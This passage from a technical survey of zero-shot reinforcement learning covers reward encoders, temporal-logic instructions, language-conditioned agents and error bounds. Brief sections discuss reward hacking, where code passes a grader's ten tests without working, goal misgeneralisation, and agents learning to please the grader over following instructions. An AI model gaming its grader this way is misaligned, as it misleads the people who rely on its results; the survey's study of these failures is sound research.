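for a set $D$ of uniformly spread samples, and the function's reconstruction is $\hat f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, g_i(x)$. Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction over many functions at once. The policy then takes $c$ as an extra input, and any standard algorithm can train it.

The map from functions to vectors is linear, so if $f_3 = a f_1 + b f_2$, then $c_{f_3} = a\, c_{f_1} + b\, c_{f_2}$. The encoder can therefore represent any weighted sum of its training functions. For Task B, the vectors for red and blue determine the vector for every pair of reward weights, including $(1, -1)$.

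The guarantee covers the vector but not the policy. An agent trained only on positive rewards would receive a correct description of $(1, -1)$ but would not have been trained to act on it. Nikulski and colleagues make a related comparison, in which successor features need the stronger assumption that rewards are linear but transfer better to new tasks.

In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, the agent had to infer a goal location from 10,000 reward samples. A deep Q-learning agent with a function encoder had a 20% higher success rate than the multi-task baselines. It also learned from less data than an agent with a transformer, which took four times as long to train. Memory limits allowed the transformers only 200 to 400 samples at a time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a transformer could encode rewards with better hardware. Every reward function in the test had also appeared in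 training, so the experiment shows that the vector identifies familiar tasks well, but not how the policy would do on held-out ones.

A follow-up, *Function Encoders* (2025), trains the basis functions with least squares and proves a universal approximation theorem for them.

### FRE beside newer methods

Recent work on zero-shot agents has mostly built on successor features and FB. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) group FRE with function encoders and call successor features and FB the state of the art. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FRE as a promising direction largely separate from its own. The baselines in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) are FB, TD-JEPA and HILP, a 2024 method that arranges states in a space where distance reflects travel time.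 *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) also uses HILP and FB as baselines.

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports returns out of 1,000 for the walker's walking and running tasks on ExORL data. The averages of the two tasks' returns, as percentages, can be compared indirectly with the 2024 velocity scores.

| Walker, walking and running | 2024 tests | 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|
| FRE | 34 | – |
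| Successor features | 38 | 40 |
| FB | 64 | 64 |
| HILP | – | 58 |
| BREEZE, the 2025 paper's method | – | 61 |

FB and SF each score almost the same in both sets of tests, which suggests that the scales match, although the SF agents used different features and the 2025 figures come from the best point in each training run. If the scales do match, FRE is far behind both FB and the newer methods on these two tasks. There is no such comparison for goals and irregular rewards.

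FRE's two main ideas have also appeared in work on FB. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025) treat FB's linear task encoding as a core limitation in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*. They instead compute the task vector in stages, with later features depending on earlier entries, which makes the encoding nonlinear.

The other idea is to choose the training tasks carefully. Bendib and colleagues study agents that train on task vectors drawn uniformly from all directions. They prove that, averaged over such tasks, the variance of returns between policies equals the total variance of the policies' discounted features divided by the dimension $d$. If behaviour varies in five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the variance of returns is 1 for $d = 5$ and 0.1 for $d = 50$. When $d$ is large, good and bad policies earn nearly the same return,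 and training noise hides the difference. Bendib and colleagues instead take a recorded stretch of behaviour, add up its discounted features and use the direction of the sum as a training task. This raised performance by 20% on average across several benchmarks and base methods.

### Task C: 104 unrelated rewards

FRE can take reward samples from Task C as it can from any other task. Thirty-two random draws cover about 28 different cells. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of those cells has a reward of about 0.97 on average, so the samples contain enough information for a good policy.

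The encoder is unlikely to pass that information on, because it learned to summarise goals, linear functions and small networks, and a random list resembles none of them. Adding random lists to the training mixture would not help. The decoder has to predict the rewards in other cells, and the sampled rewards contain no information about those, so its best prediction is the average reward whatever the samples are. Since the penalty increases with the amount of information in $z$, the encoder would learn to store nothing about such a list.

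An FB agent given the rewards of all 104 cells retains part of the list even when the rewards are random. To do something similar, FRE would need a decoder also trained to reproduce the sampled rewards, and a policy network trained on many such lists.

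## Instructions as context, from temporal-logic formulas to sentences

Functional reward encoding needs someone to label a few dozen states with rewards, and a goal-conditioned policy needs a complete goal state. People usually give instructions instead, such as "take the crate to the loading bay, but keep out of the red zone". A policy conditioned on an instruction receives no goal state or rewards at test time. It is trained on instructions paired with rewards, and will follow a new instruction correctly only if it has learned from those pairs how to interpret one.

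A program can compute the reward from a task description written in a formal language such as temporal logic, so the description and the reward match exactly. When the description is an ordinary sentence, the match depends on which training tasks people wrote.

### Task D as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences of events. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, such as "the agent is in cell $x$", which are true or false in each state. A labelling function gives the propositions that are true in a given state. Formulas can use "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$), along with operators that refer to time. $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some point", $\mathsf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until".

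| Formula | Meaning in the maze |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{F}\,x$ | reach $x$ |
| $\mathsf{F}(x \wedge \mathsf{F}\,y)$ | reach $x$, and after that $y$ |
| $\neg z\ \mathsf{U}\ x$ | reach $x$ without entering $z$ first |
| $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,x \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,y$ | keep returning to both $x$ and $y$ for ever |
| $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,\text{red}$ | get to a red cell at some point and never leave red again |

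The formula in the second row is Task D. An algorithm can turn any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state when certain propositions become true. The automaton for Task D starts in state $q_0$, moves to $q_1$ when the agent enters $x$, then to the accepting state $q_2$ when the agent enters $y$. Entering $y$ before $x$ leaves it in $q_0$.

The policy then receives the automaton's state as well as the agent's cell. A reward on the current cell cannot record what came before, so Task D needed a hand-made entry for the visit to $x$. The automaton supplies one for any formula and also determines when to switch from $x$ to $y$. The formula stays fixed for the whole episode, as the definition of a contextual MDP requires.

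Endless tasks need a different rule for success, and a Büchi automaton provides one by accepting a behaviour if it takes the automaton through an accepting state infinitely often. For $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,x \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,y$, the automaton completes a loop each time the agent has visited both cells. The last formula in the table is harder because no observation marks the start of the final stay on red. The agent therefore gets an extra action whose only effect is to declare that the stay has begun. After that, any step off red counts as failure.

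### Describing a formula the policy has not met

In Task D, $q_1$ means that $x$ is done and $y$ is still to come. In another formula's automaton, $q_1$ could mean something else, so the state's number is useless as a context for new formulas. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead describes each state by what remains to be done. Its method handles a new formula as follows.

1. It builds the formula's automaton.
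2. From the automaton's current state, it searches for every path that leads to an accepting state and can keep returning there.
3. It turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence, which lists for every step the propositions that advance the automaton along the path and those that would divert it.
4. A value network estimates how well the policy would do on each sequence from the agent's present position, and the method picks the best.
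5. The policy acts with that sequence as its context until the automaton changes state. The method then returns to step 2.

Task D has one sequence at the start, "reach $x$, then reach $y$", with nothing to avoid. An instruction to reach green or yellow and never touch blue gives two sequences, and the value network can select yellow if blue zones surround the green zone.

The agent trains on random reach-avoid sequences, one per episode, rather than on formulas. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something on the avoid list, which also ends the episode. The sequences start short and grow to at most three steps.

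The search in step 2 is a kind of planning, so the method is not zero-shot in the strict sense of Di Ventura and colleagues. But the method searches only the automaton and does not simulate the environment.

### Why the policy needs the later steps too

An agent could also follow the automaton by taking one proposition at a time as its goal. GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that Jackermeier and Abate use as a baseline, does this. The resulting behaviour can be suboptimal because the best way to reach the first goal can depend on the second.

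Suppose the task is to reach any red cell and then any blue one. One red cell is 2 moves west of the agent, another is 3 moves east, and a blue cell is 2 moves beyond the eastern red one. An agent given only the red goal at first goes west and needs 9 moves to finish the task, while an agent given both goals from the start goes east and needs 5.

Sometimes the wrong first step makes the task impossible. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid in which the agent has to fetch a parcel and then a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. One-way conveyor belts lead to two rooms, each with a parcel and only one of the tools. An agent that is first given only "parcel" has to guess the room, so it succeeds at most half the time. The paper's agent, which was given the whole formula as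 context, quickly learned the best policy.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness with a simulated robot and coloured zones. When the robot first enters a purple zone, every green zone disappears. On three tasks designed around this rule, a method that pursues one subgoal at a time succeeded in 49% to 65% of episodes, even with observations simplified by hand. The paper's own method, StructLTL, lets the policy attend to later steps and succeeded in 92% to 94%.

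### Short training sequences, long test formulas

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three environments: a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two places; a robot that drives between coloured zones; and a flat world with overlapping regions. Each agent trained for 15 million steps. On 16 complicated formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes. In the zone environment, it needed 23% to 42% fewer steps than GCRL-LTL.

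The second baseline, LTL2Action, feeds the formula's syntax tree to a neural network, which must learn from rewards what the temporal operators mean. The table gives success rates in percent on three harder tests. The first two use the letter grid, where no training sequence had more than three steps.

| Test | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 letters in a set order | 89 | 93 | 98 |
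| 6 letters in order, with another letter to avoid before each | 13 | 62 | 95 |
| Zones where the obvious choice is unsafe | 50 | 9 | 80 |

Longer sequences are a fairly mild test of generalisation. The automaton drops each step once the agent has completed it, so the policy always works on the first remaining step. DeepLTL's network also reads the sequence from the end backwards, which gives the nearest steps the most influence. A policy that completes each step 99.8% of the time completes twelve of them about 98% of the time. The methods differ much more in how well they handle the letters to avoid.

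DeepLTL did worse on a two-letter task with five other letters to avoid, succeeding in 82% of episodes, than on a formula whose automaton has 656 states, where it succeeded in 98%. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that difficulty depends mainly on the environment. That is plausible, since five forbidden letters block 10 of the 49 squares. But training never used more than three forbidden letters per step, so the test also went beyond the training range, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

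GCRL-LTL is the only baseline for endless tasks because LTL2Action cannot handle them. When the task was to keep visiting blue and green, DeepLTL averaged 4.2 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL averaged 3.1. When the task was to reach blue and stay there, DeepLTL stayed for an average of 563 steps and GCRL-LTL for 266.

DeepLTL maximises discounted visits to accepting states, not the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose one action always leads to a loop that passes an accepting state every second step, while another has a 1% risk of permanent failure but otherwise leads to a loop that passes one on every step. With a discount of 0.95, the safe action is worth 10.3 and the risky one 19.8, so the agent chooses the risky one. Jackermeier and Abate describe a remedy, discounting only the visits to accepting states and not the steps in between, but they keep ordinary discounting because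 it rewards speed. For a safety rule, this choice of discounting matters more than a few percentage points of success rate.

### Unseen combinations, huge automata and continuous parameters

DeepLTL describes each step as a set of acceptable situations, and these sets grow quickly when several propositions can hold at once. Four independent propositions have 16 combinations, four of which satisfy "$a$ and not $c$". StructLTL instead gives the policy the short formula, encoded by a network that first combines the propositions within each "and" and then the results across each "or".

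In a simulated warehouse, an agent that carries a crate and a vase in region A makes three propositions true at once. Jackermeier and colleagues trained on conditions that joined at most two propositions and tested on six tasks that joined three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes, while DeepLTL succeeded in 70% to 78% on three of the tasks and only 4% to 12% on the other three. StructLTL also kept a high success rate on tasks up to 12 steps deep after training on sequences of at most two steps.

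The search over paths is another bottleneck. Abate and colleagues avoid it with an automaton that labels each state with the formula still to be satisfied and builds the state only when the agent reaches it. The policy receives numbers computed from that label. One measures how much closer each proposition would bring the formula to being true. "Visit red, and at some point stay on yellow for good" has two unsatisfied parts, and only one of their four true-false combinations makes the formula true, so it scores 0.25. After a visit to red, only one part is left and the score is 0.5. The gain of 0.25 indicates to the policy that red is useful now. The measure is crude, since the impossible "visit red and never be on red" also scores 0.25, but other numbers record which propositions will matter after the next one.

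In the letter grid, one family of tasks had automata with 1,072 states on average. DeepLTL produced no action within 600 seconds on these tasks, and LTL2Action succeeded 12% of the time. The new method, SemLTL, succeeded 91% of the time and built fewer than seven states per episode. On zone tasks with about 83 states, where DeepLTL's search could finish, DeepLTL scored 98% and SemLTL 93%, so exhaustive search is still useful when the formula is small enough.

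All these methods start from a fixed list of propositions. In the four-room maze, Task D would need 104 propositions, one per cell, and the policy would have to learn each one separately. This is the serial-number problem again, because nothing in proposition 57 shows that its cell is next to the cell of proposition 58. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with templates such as "at position $p$" and feeds the value of $p$ into the task description. It also adds a reward for getting closer to the next subgoal, in a form that does not change the best policy. In the paper's hardest environment, success rose from nearly zero to between 75% and 97%.

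A person still has to supply the labelling function that identifies which propositions are true. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) presents a method that learns this function from raw observations while training the policy, using only the formulas and the recorded trajectories.

### Generated games and written instructions

Training on a stream of generated descriptions became prominent with XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds from Google DeepMind. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's researchers defined each goal as a combination of relations, such as holding a yellow sphere or being near a purple cube, and gave it to the agent as an input. Their generator produced millions of different tasks. The agents could then take part in hand-designed games that had been kept out of training, such as hide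 and seek and capture the flag. These games were built from familiar relations, much like StructLTL's three-way combinations.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) then hid part of each task. Objects could turn into other objects under rules the agent did not see, so it had to experiment over several attempts and remember the results. Like the agent that tries red, loses 1 and settles on blue, it adapts to the task during the test, which is a different ability from reading a complete description.

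Instructions in natural language are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) introduces MMBench, a benchmark of 200 simulated control tasks for training and 20 held out for testing. The training tasks, 159 of which come from earlier work, cover many kinds of body, and each has a written instruction and demonstrations. The paper also presents Newt, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environments. Newt first trains on the demonstrations and then practises on all the tasks together, with each task's instruction as context.

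Nicklas Hansen and co-authors report that Newt adapts rapidly to unseen tasks, but this adaptation involves further training, so the result is not zero-shot. In the model card for the released versions, which AlphaNeural reproduces, the developers write that they do not expect reliable performance on new tasks without some fine-tuning.

The number of training tasks helps explain why. DeepLTL's training in the letter grid allows about 14,400 different steps, and so roughly three trillion sequences of three, while Newt has 200 instructions. Policies commonly receive such instructions as 512 numbers from a text encoder, and 200 points span at most 199 of those 512 dimensions. A new sentence's encoding therefore almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the training sentences. The policy has to rely on the encoder to place instructions with similar solutions close together, but "walk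 forwards" and "walk backwards" differ by one word and call for opposite behaviour.

A better representation of states and tasks helps. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Newt with MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict the next state, the reward and the end of the episode, but does not plan with those predictions. After 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of MMBench tasks. On unseen tasks, it also performed better from the start and improved faster with a little training. But Newt's zero-shot performance is unreliable, so starting from a better level than Newt does not yet mean that MR.Q can follow any new instruction.

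Short descriptions can be enough when tasks vary in only a few known ways. In *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate recorded behaviour and gave it either a demonstration of the new task or the task's parameters, such as a target position or speed. The parameters worked as well as the demonstration or better. However, the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, and someone has to know which parameters matter.

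Language models trained by reinforcement learning are also contextual policies. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text and the prompt is the context. Song and colleagues draw a similar parallel when they call a goal state a special prompt for a transformer. During training, a grader scores the response. The grader may be a person, a model of human preferences or a program that checks the answer. The language model usually has no access to the scoring rule, so it has to learn from the scores what prompts require. It has a large advantage over Newt because it has already learned from a huge body of text how sentences relate to each other, so a new instruction is usually close to something familiar. But the grader may not score exactly what the prompt requires. If the task is to write a working program and the grader runs ten tests, code that passes only those tests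 gets the full reward.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong objective

An agent can fail at a new instruction by acting incompetently, or by competently pursuing an objective its designers did not intend. The second failure, when it happens outside the training distribution, is called goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose an agent trains on two instructions, "go to the red cross" and "go to the blue ring". An agent that pays attention only to shape gets full reward on both. If it is then told to go to the red ring in a maze that also contains a blue ring, it will walk efficiently to whichever ring is nearer. This problem doesn't show up in its training scores, because every cross in training was red and every ring was blue.

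In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which features of a goal an agent learns. Their agents see an image of an 8 × 8 maze and receive no instruction, so each agent's goal comes entirely from its training. The goal is an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence, with 3 million steps per goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents, and a larger set of 298 includes agents that trained with a distracting object in the maze. Brown and Young tested the agents by placing two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included a colour or shape that no agent had seen before.

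The agents' choices were orderly, although nothing in training determined how they should choose. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent using some of the pairs, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape influenced choices more than colour, and the cross had the strongest influence. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When both goals shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger and hindered learning of the second goal's new features.

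Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model. Each feature has a weight, an object's value is the sum of its features' weights, and training raises the weights of the current goal's features until the goal's value reaches a target. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, every weight starts at 0 and the target is 4.

| Weight after training | Red | Black | Cross |
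|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, goal is a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stage 2, goal is a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In stage 2, the black cross starts with a value of 2 because of its shape, so the remaining 2 points are split between the weights for black and cross. The red cross is now worth 5 and the black cross 4. The model therefore predicts that the agent will choose the red cross about 73% of the time when both are present, although its latest training rewarded only black crosses. An agent trained on black crosses alone would have a weight of 2 for black and none for red.

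The full model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last goal fitted worse. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than the set of goals the agent has met. The evidence comes from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run per agent. The influence of shapes in particular reflects how image networks learn.

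More varied training tasks should make accidental links such as "crosses are red" rarer. A habit of walking to crosses would then earn reward in a smaller share of tasks, so training should favour strategies that work in nearly all of them. Following the instruction is one such strategy. Another is working out what the grader rewards and doing that, and variety alone does not favour the first over the second. The two strategies earn the same score whenever the grader rewards exactly what the instruction specifies, so telling them apart requires test cases where the instruction and the reward differ.

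## Which new tasks each approach can accept, and where its errors come from

A context can specify only tasks of the form it assumes. The table compares five kinds of context on tasks A to D in the 104-cell maze. The fixed features mark red and blue cells. The learned features come from a forward-backward (FB) representation with fewer than 104 dimensions. The reward encoder is functional reward encoding (FRE), trained on its usual mixture of reward functions.

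| Context | A: reach a new cell | B: $a$ per red step, $b$ per blue step | C: 104 unrelated rewards | D: visit $x$, then $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | Yes. The cell is the context. | No. A goal cannot weigh red against blue. | No. A goal has one end point and no amounts. | Only if the state records the visit to $x$. |
| Fixed colour features | No. Neither feature marks the cell. | Yes. The weights are $(a, b)$. | No. All red cells share one reward, and plain cells get none. | No. Neither feature marks $x$ or $y$. |
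| Learned features | Yes, though a short vector may blur the goal into its neighbours. | Mostly. Large patches of colour survive better than scattered cells. | In part. With 50 dimensions, about half the variation survives. | Only if the state records the visit to $x$. |
| Reward encoder | Yes, if the samples include the goal. | Poorly if the colours are scattered, unless training included such rewards. | Hardly. It accepts the samples but loses most of their content. | Only if the state records the visit to $x$. |
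| Temporal-logic formula | Yes, if the cell has its own proposition. | No. A formula is true or false and has no amounts. | No, for the same reason. | Yes. The automaton records the visit. |

No context in the table handles both B and D without help, because B needs amounts and D needs memory. A person can easily want a task that needs both, such as 3 per red step until the agent reaches $x$ and 3 per blue step afterwards. A reward machine, an automaton with a separate reward function for each state, can express such a task.

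### What a goal costs as a weighted sum

Any goal can be written as reward weights if every cell has its own feature. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of 104 numbers with a 1 in the place for cell $s$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $e_g$ be the same kind of list for the goal $g$. Then

$$\mathbb{1}(s = g) = \phi(s)^\top e_g$$

No shorter list of features can express all 104 goals exactly. If each goal's reward function is one row of a table with a column for each cell, the table has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is 104. With $d$ features, every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows, which limits the rank to at most $d$, so $d$ must be at least 104.

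This is practical in the maze, but four cubes with 20 possible spots each require 160,000 features, whereas a goal-conditioned network only needs the four positions as input. Using this shorter input means giving up the linear structure, so the network has no formula for the value of a new goal and has to interpolate.

A few features are enough if the reward may change. Suppose the agent pays the squared distance between its coordinates and the goal's on every step:

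$$-\lVert s - g \rVert^2 = 2\, s^\top g - \lVert s \rVert^2 - \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same on every step, so it does not affect the best policy as long as the episode continues after arrival. The only features needed for every goal in a flat maze are then the two coordinates and their squared length. But maximising this reward is a different task from reaching the goal. If the goal is two cells away behind a long wall and the doorway is five cells along, staying put gives a penalty of 4 per step, or 80 in total at a discount of 0.95. Walking round gives a total penalty of about 124 because the route first leads away from the goal, so the best policy for this reward never reaches the goal.

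### What a reward on the current state cannot express

Successor features, FB and FRE all assume that the reward depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as what a person wants, separately from the reward used to communicate it. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no reward of this form can express.

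One example has two states with two actions each, which gives four deterministic policies. Suppose a person accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states, and has no preference among the other three. To express this, a reward function must make all three optimal.

1. The policies "first, first" and "second, first" differ only in the first state. If both are optimal, both actions are optimal there.
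2. The policies "first, first" and "first, second" differ only in the second state. If both are optimal, both actions are optimal there too.
3. The forbidden policy therefore consists of optimal actions, which makes it optimal as well.

A reward can still rank the three acceptable policies above the forbidden one by being lower for the second action in both states. But it then also ranks "first, first" above the other two acceptable policies, a preference the person did not have. As with Task D, adding memory solves this problem. If the state records where the agent has used the second action, the reward can penalise only its use in the other state.

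Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. A designer could therefore check a small task before training.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) replaces such counterexamples with exact conditions for three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. A variant of Task B illustrates the difficulty with several objectives. Four policies collect discounted totals of red and blue of (20, 0), (0, 20), (9, 9) and (0, 0), and a person wants a balance, measured by the product of the two totals. The third policy scores 81 and the others score 0. No pair of reward weights makes the third policy better than all the others. If at least one weight is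 positive, one of the single-colour policies earns more. Otherwise, the fourth policy, which collects nothing, earns at least as much.

### Objectives that depend on the whole pattern of visits

A policy's return is a weighted sum of its discounted visits, with the rewards as weights. The product of two such sums is also a function of the visits, but it is not a weighted sum of them. Objectives defined as any function of the visits are known as general utilities. They include visiting states as evenly as possible and matching a demonstrator's visits.

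FB cannot optimise all of these objectives, even with a perfect factorisation, because it selects the highest-valued action and so tends to produce deterministic policies. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the objective is to use both actions equally often. The best policy chooses each action with probability one half. No reward makes this the only optimal policy, because a reward that favours one action makes always choosing that action optimal, and a reward that favours neither makes every policy optimal.

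Bagatella and colleagues' method adds a bonus for randomness to each policy's value during training, and the length of the task vector $z$ sets the size of the bonus. A vector of length 0 gives a policy that picks actions at random, and as the length approaches 1, the policy approaches the deterministic one that ordinary FB would learn. They prove that, for any differentiable function of the visits, some vector gives a policy as close to the best as desired. The proof assumes exact training and a vector with as many dimensions as the environment requires, which is infinitely many in a continuous environment.

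The method has to search for the right vector. In the experiments, it drew 1,024 random vectors, estimated where each policy would go, computed the objective and kept the best. In a simple environment where the first action decides the agent's final position, the score for even exploration rose from 0.37 with FB to 0.90. The score for an objective with a constraint rose from 0 to 0.65, but varied greatly between the three training runs. Both methods scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. These figures rely on a separate generative model that predicts where each policy goes. Without it, the exploration score was 0.49.

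The gains on simulated robots are harder to interpret because they come largely from more random actions, which the training bonus rewards directly, and less from reaching more places. On the walker, the evenness of visits to state-action pairs rose from 9.9 to 18.0, but the evenness of visits to states alone rose only from 12.6 to 14.0. In the maze, the difference for states alone was within the error margin.

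Di Ventura and colleagues call the strictest form of zero-shot method instant extraction, meaning that the work at test time does not grow with the number of stored behaviours. FB, FRE and universal successor features with a single policy vector meet this standard. GPI over a large library and the search over 1,024 vectors do not, although both only select among policies already learned in training.

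### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the loss on a new task into three parts. Inference error occurs when the method cannot find the best policy even with accurate predictions, for instance because GPI has only a few policies to compare. Reward error occurs when the task description does not match the reward. Approximation error comes from inaccuracies in the learned networks or tables.

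The table gives a bound on each part. The weights $w_r$ best fit the new reward, $w_i$ are the weights of stored policy $i$, and a tilde marks a learned version of a quantity. Double bars mean the largest size over all states and actions, or the length of a vector. The constants are $k = 2/(1-\gamma)$ and $c = 3/(1-\gamma) + 1$, which are 40 and 61 at a discount of 0.95.

| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
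|---|---|---|---|
| Stored library with GPI | $k\,\lVert\phi\rVert \min_i \lVert w_r - w_i\rVert$ | $k\,\lVert r - \phi^\top w_r\rVert$ | $k\,\lVert w_r\rVert \max_i \lVert\psi_i - \tilde\psi_i\rVert$ |
| Universal successor features | none | $k\,\lVert r - \phi^\top w_r\rVert$ | $k\,\lVert w_r\rVert\,\lVert\psi_{w_r} - \tilde\psi_{w_r}\rVert$ |
| Forward-backward | $c\,\lVert r\rVert\,(\lVert\varepsilon_1\rVert + \lVert\varepsilon_2\rVert)$ | none | $\lVert z_r\rVert\,\lVert F - \tilde F\rVert + c\,\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert F^\top B - \tilde F^\top \tilde B\rVert$ |
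| Direct methods, such as goal-conditioned values and FRE | none | $\lVert r - \tilde r\rVert/(1-\gamma)$ | $\lVert Q^*_{\tilde r} - \tilde Q\rVert$ |

For FB, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ measure how far the best product $F^\top B$ is from the true successor measure, averaged over the data, one for the policy that the task vector should select and the other for the policy that the agent follows. FB has no reward error because it makes no assumption about the reward, but a short vector cannot factorise the successor measure exactly, and the resulting error counts as inference error.

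The factor of 40 is easiest to see in the reward error. If the reward predicted from the features is off by at most 0.05 on any step, the predicted value of any policy is off by at most $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. The best policy can be undervalued by 1 and another overvalued by 1, so the agent can lose up to 2 by choosing the wrong one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 20, so the loss is up to a tenth of it. The loss can reach this bound. Suppose one loop gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0.9, but both have the same features and a predicted reward of 0.95. An agent that picks the second loop loses exactly 2.

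The bound quickly becomes useless with coarser features. If each feature covers a block of four cells, a reward of 1 in one cell becomes 0.25 in each of the four. The misfit is 0.75 and the bound on the loss is 30, which is more than any policy's return, though the agent still has a reason to walk to the right block.

In their appendix, Di Ventura and colleagues omit the factor $k$ on the approximation error of the library and of universal successor features. The original theorem by Borsa and colleagues includes it, and a one-state example shows that it is necessary. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.02 and the other gives none, both leave the agent in place, and the stored policy always takes the rewarded action. With a discount factor of 0.95, the true scores are 0.4 for the rewarded action and $0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.38$ for the other. If the agent underestimates the first score by 0.011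 and overestimates the second by 0.011, it always chooses the unrewarded action and loses 0.4, which is over 36 times the error.

In the row for direct methods, $\tilde r$ can be any reward with the same task vector as $r$, and the bound uses the one that gives the smallest sum. But $\tilde r$ can be $r$ itself, which makes the sum equal to the error it is supposed to bound, so the formula describes the error but doesn't limit it. If training fitted the vector to some other reward $\tilde r$, the difference between the two rewards carries over into the values. The row also concerns the accuracy of the value estimate, and acting on an inaccurate estimate can lose much more return than the size of the estimate's error.

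### The same maze measured exactly

Di Ventura and colleagues computed these terms in the four-room maze, where each reward was a smooth bump around a goal cell. The library and universal successor features both used features that marked blocks of cells, ranging from 9 blocks of 4 × 4 cells to 104 single cells. They averaged the results for each setting over 50 random draws.

| Method | Reward error | Inference error | Approximation error |
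|---|---|---|---|
| Stored library | falls to zero with one feature per cell | grows with the number of features | smallest |
| Universal successor features | the same as for the library | none | larger, and grows with the number of features |
| Forward-backward | none | largest part, but falls as dimensions increase | larger, and grows with the number of dimensions |

All three methods had similar total error. Finer features describe rewards better but enlarge the space of possible tasks, so a library with a fixed number of policies covers less of that space, and a network trained on a fixed number of tasks has to interpolate farther.

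A second test used only four training tasks and varied the distance between the test task and the nearest training task. Greater distance caused inference error in the library, because no stored policy suited the new task. In the other two methods it caused approximation error, because their predictions for unfamiliar task vectors were poor. The library therefore needs another policy, while a universal network needs training on more varied task vectors, which can come from existing data.

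The ranking of the methods is less certain than the general trade-off. Universal successor features and FB interpolated with a simple formula that has one bump per training task, and a neural network might generalise better or worse. The smooth rewards also favour methods that lose fine detail, so FB at small dimensions would probably have a larger error on an irregular reward like Task C.

All these bounds are for a known reward. Ollivier points out that a zero-shot agent acts on its average estimate of the reward, which is the best choice only if it will learn nothing more. In the earlier example, the agent stands in a doorway between red and blue cells. One colour gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, but the agent does not know which. The average reward is 0 in every cell, so a policy for the average gains nothing by moving. An agent that tries red and switches after a loss gets a return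 of 20 if red is the rewarding colour and 17.05 if blue is, or about 18.5 on average.

### When the dynamics change

Task vectors and reward weights describe what the agent should achieve, but not how the environment responds. If the friction or the layout changes, the policy also needs a context that describes the change.

When the context is a set of known physical quantities, a single training environment can provide some information about environments with similar values. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses the derivatives of the dynamics and the reward with respect to the context. For each recorded transition, the method picks a slightly different context, uses the derivatives to adjust the next state and reward, and trains on the result as if it came from the new context.

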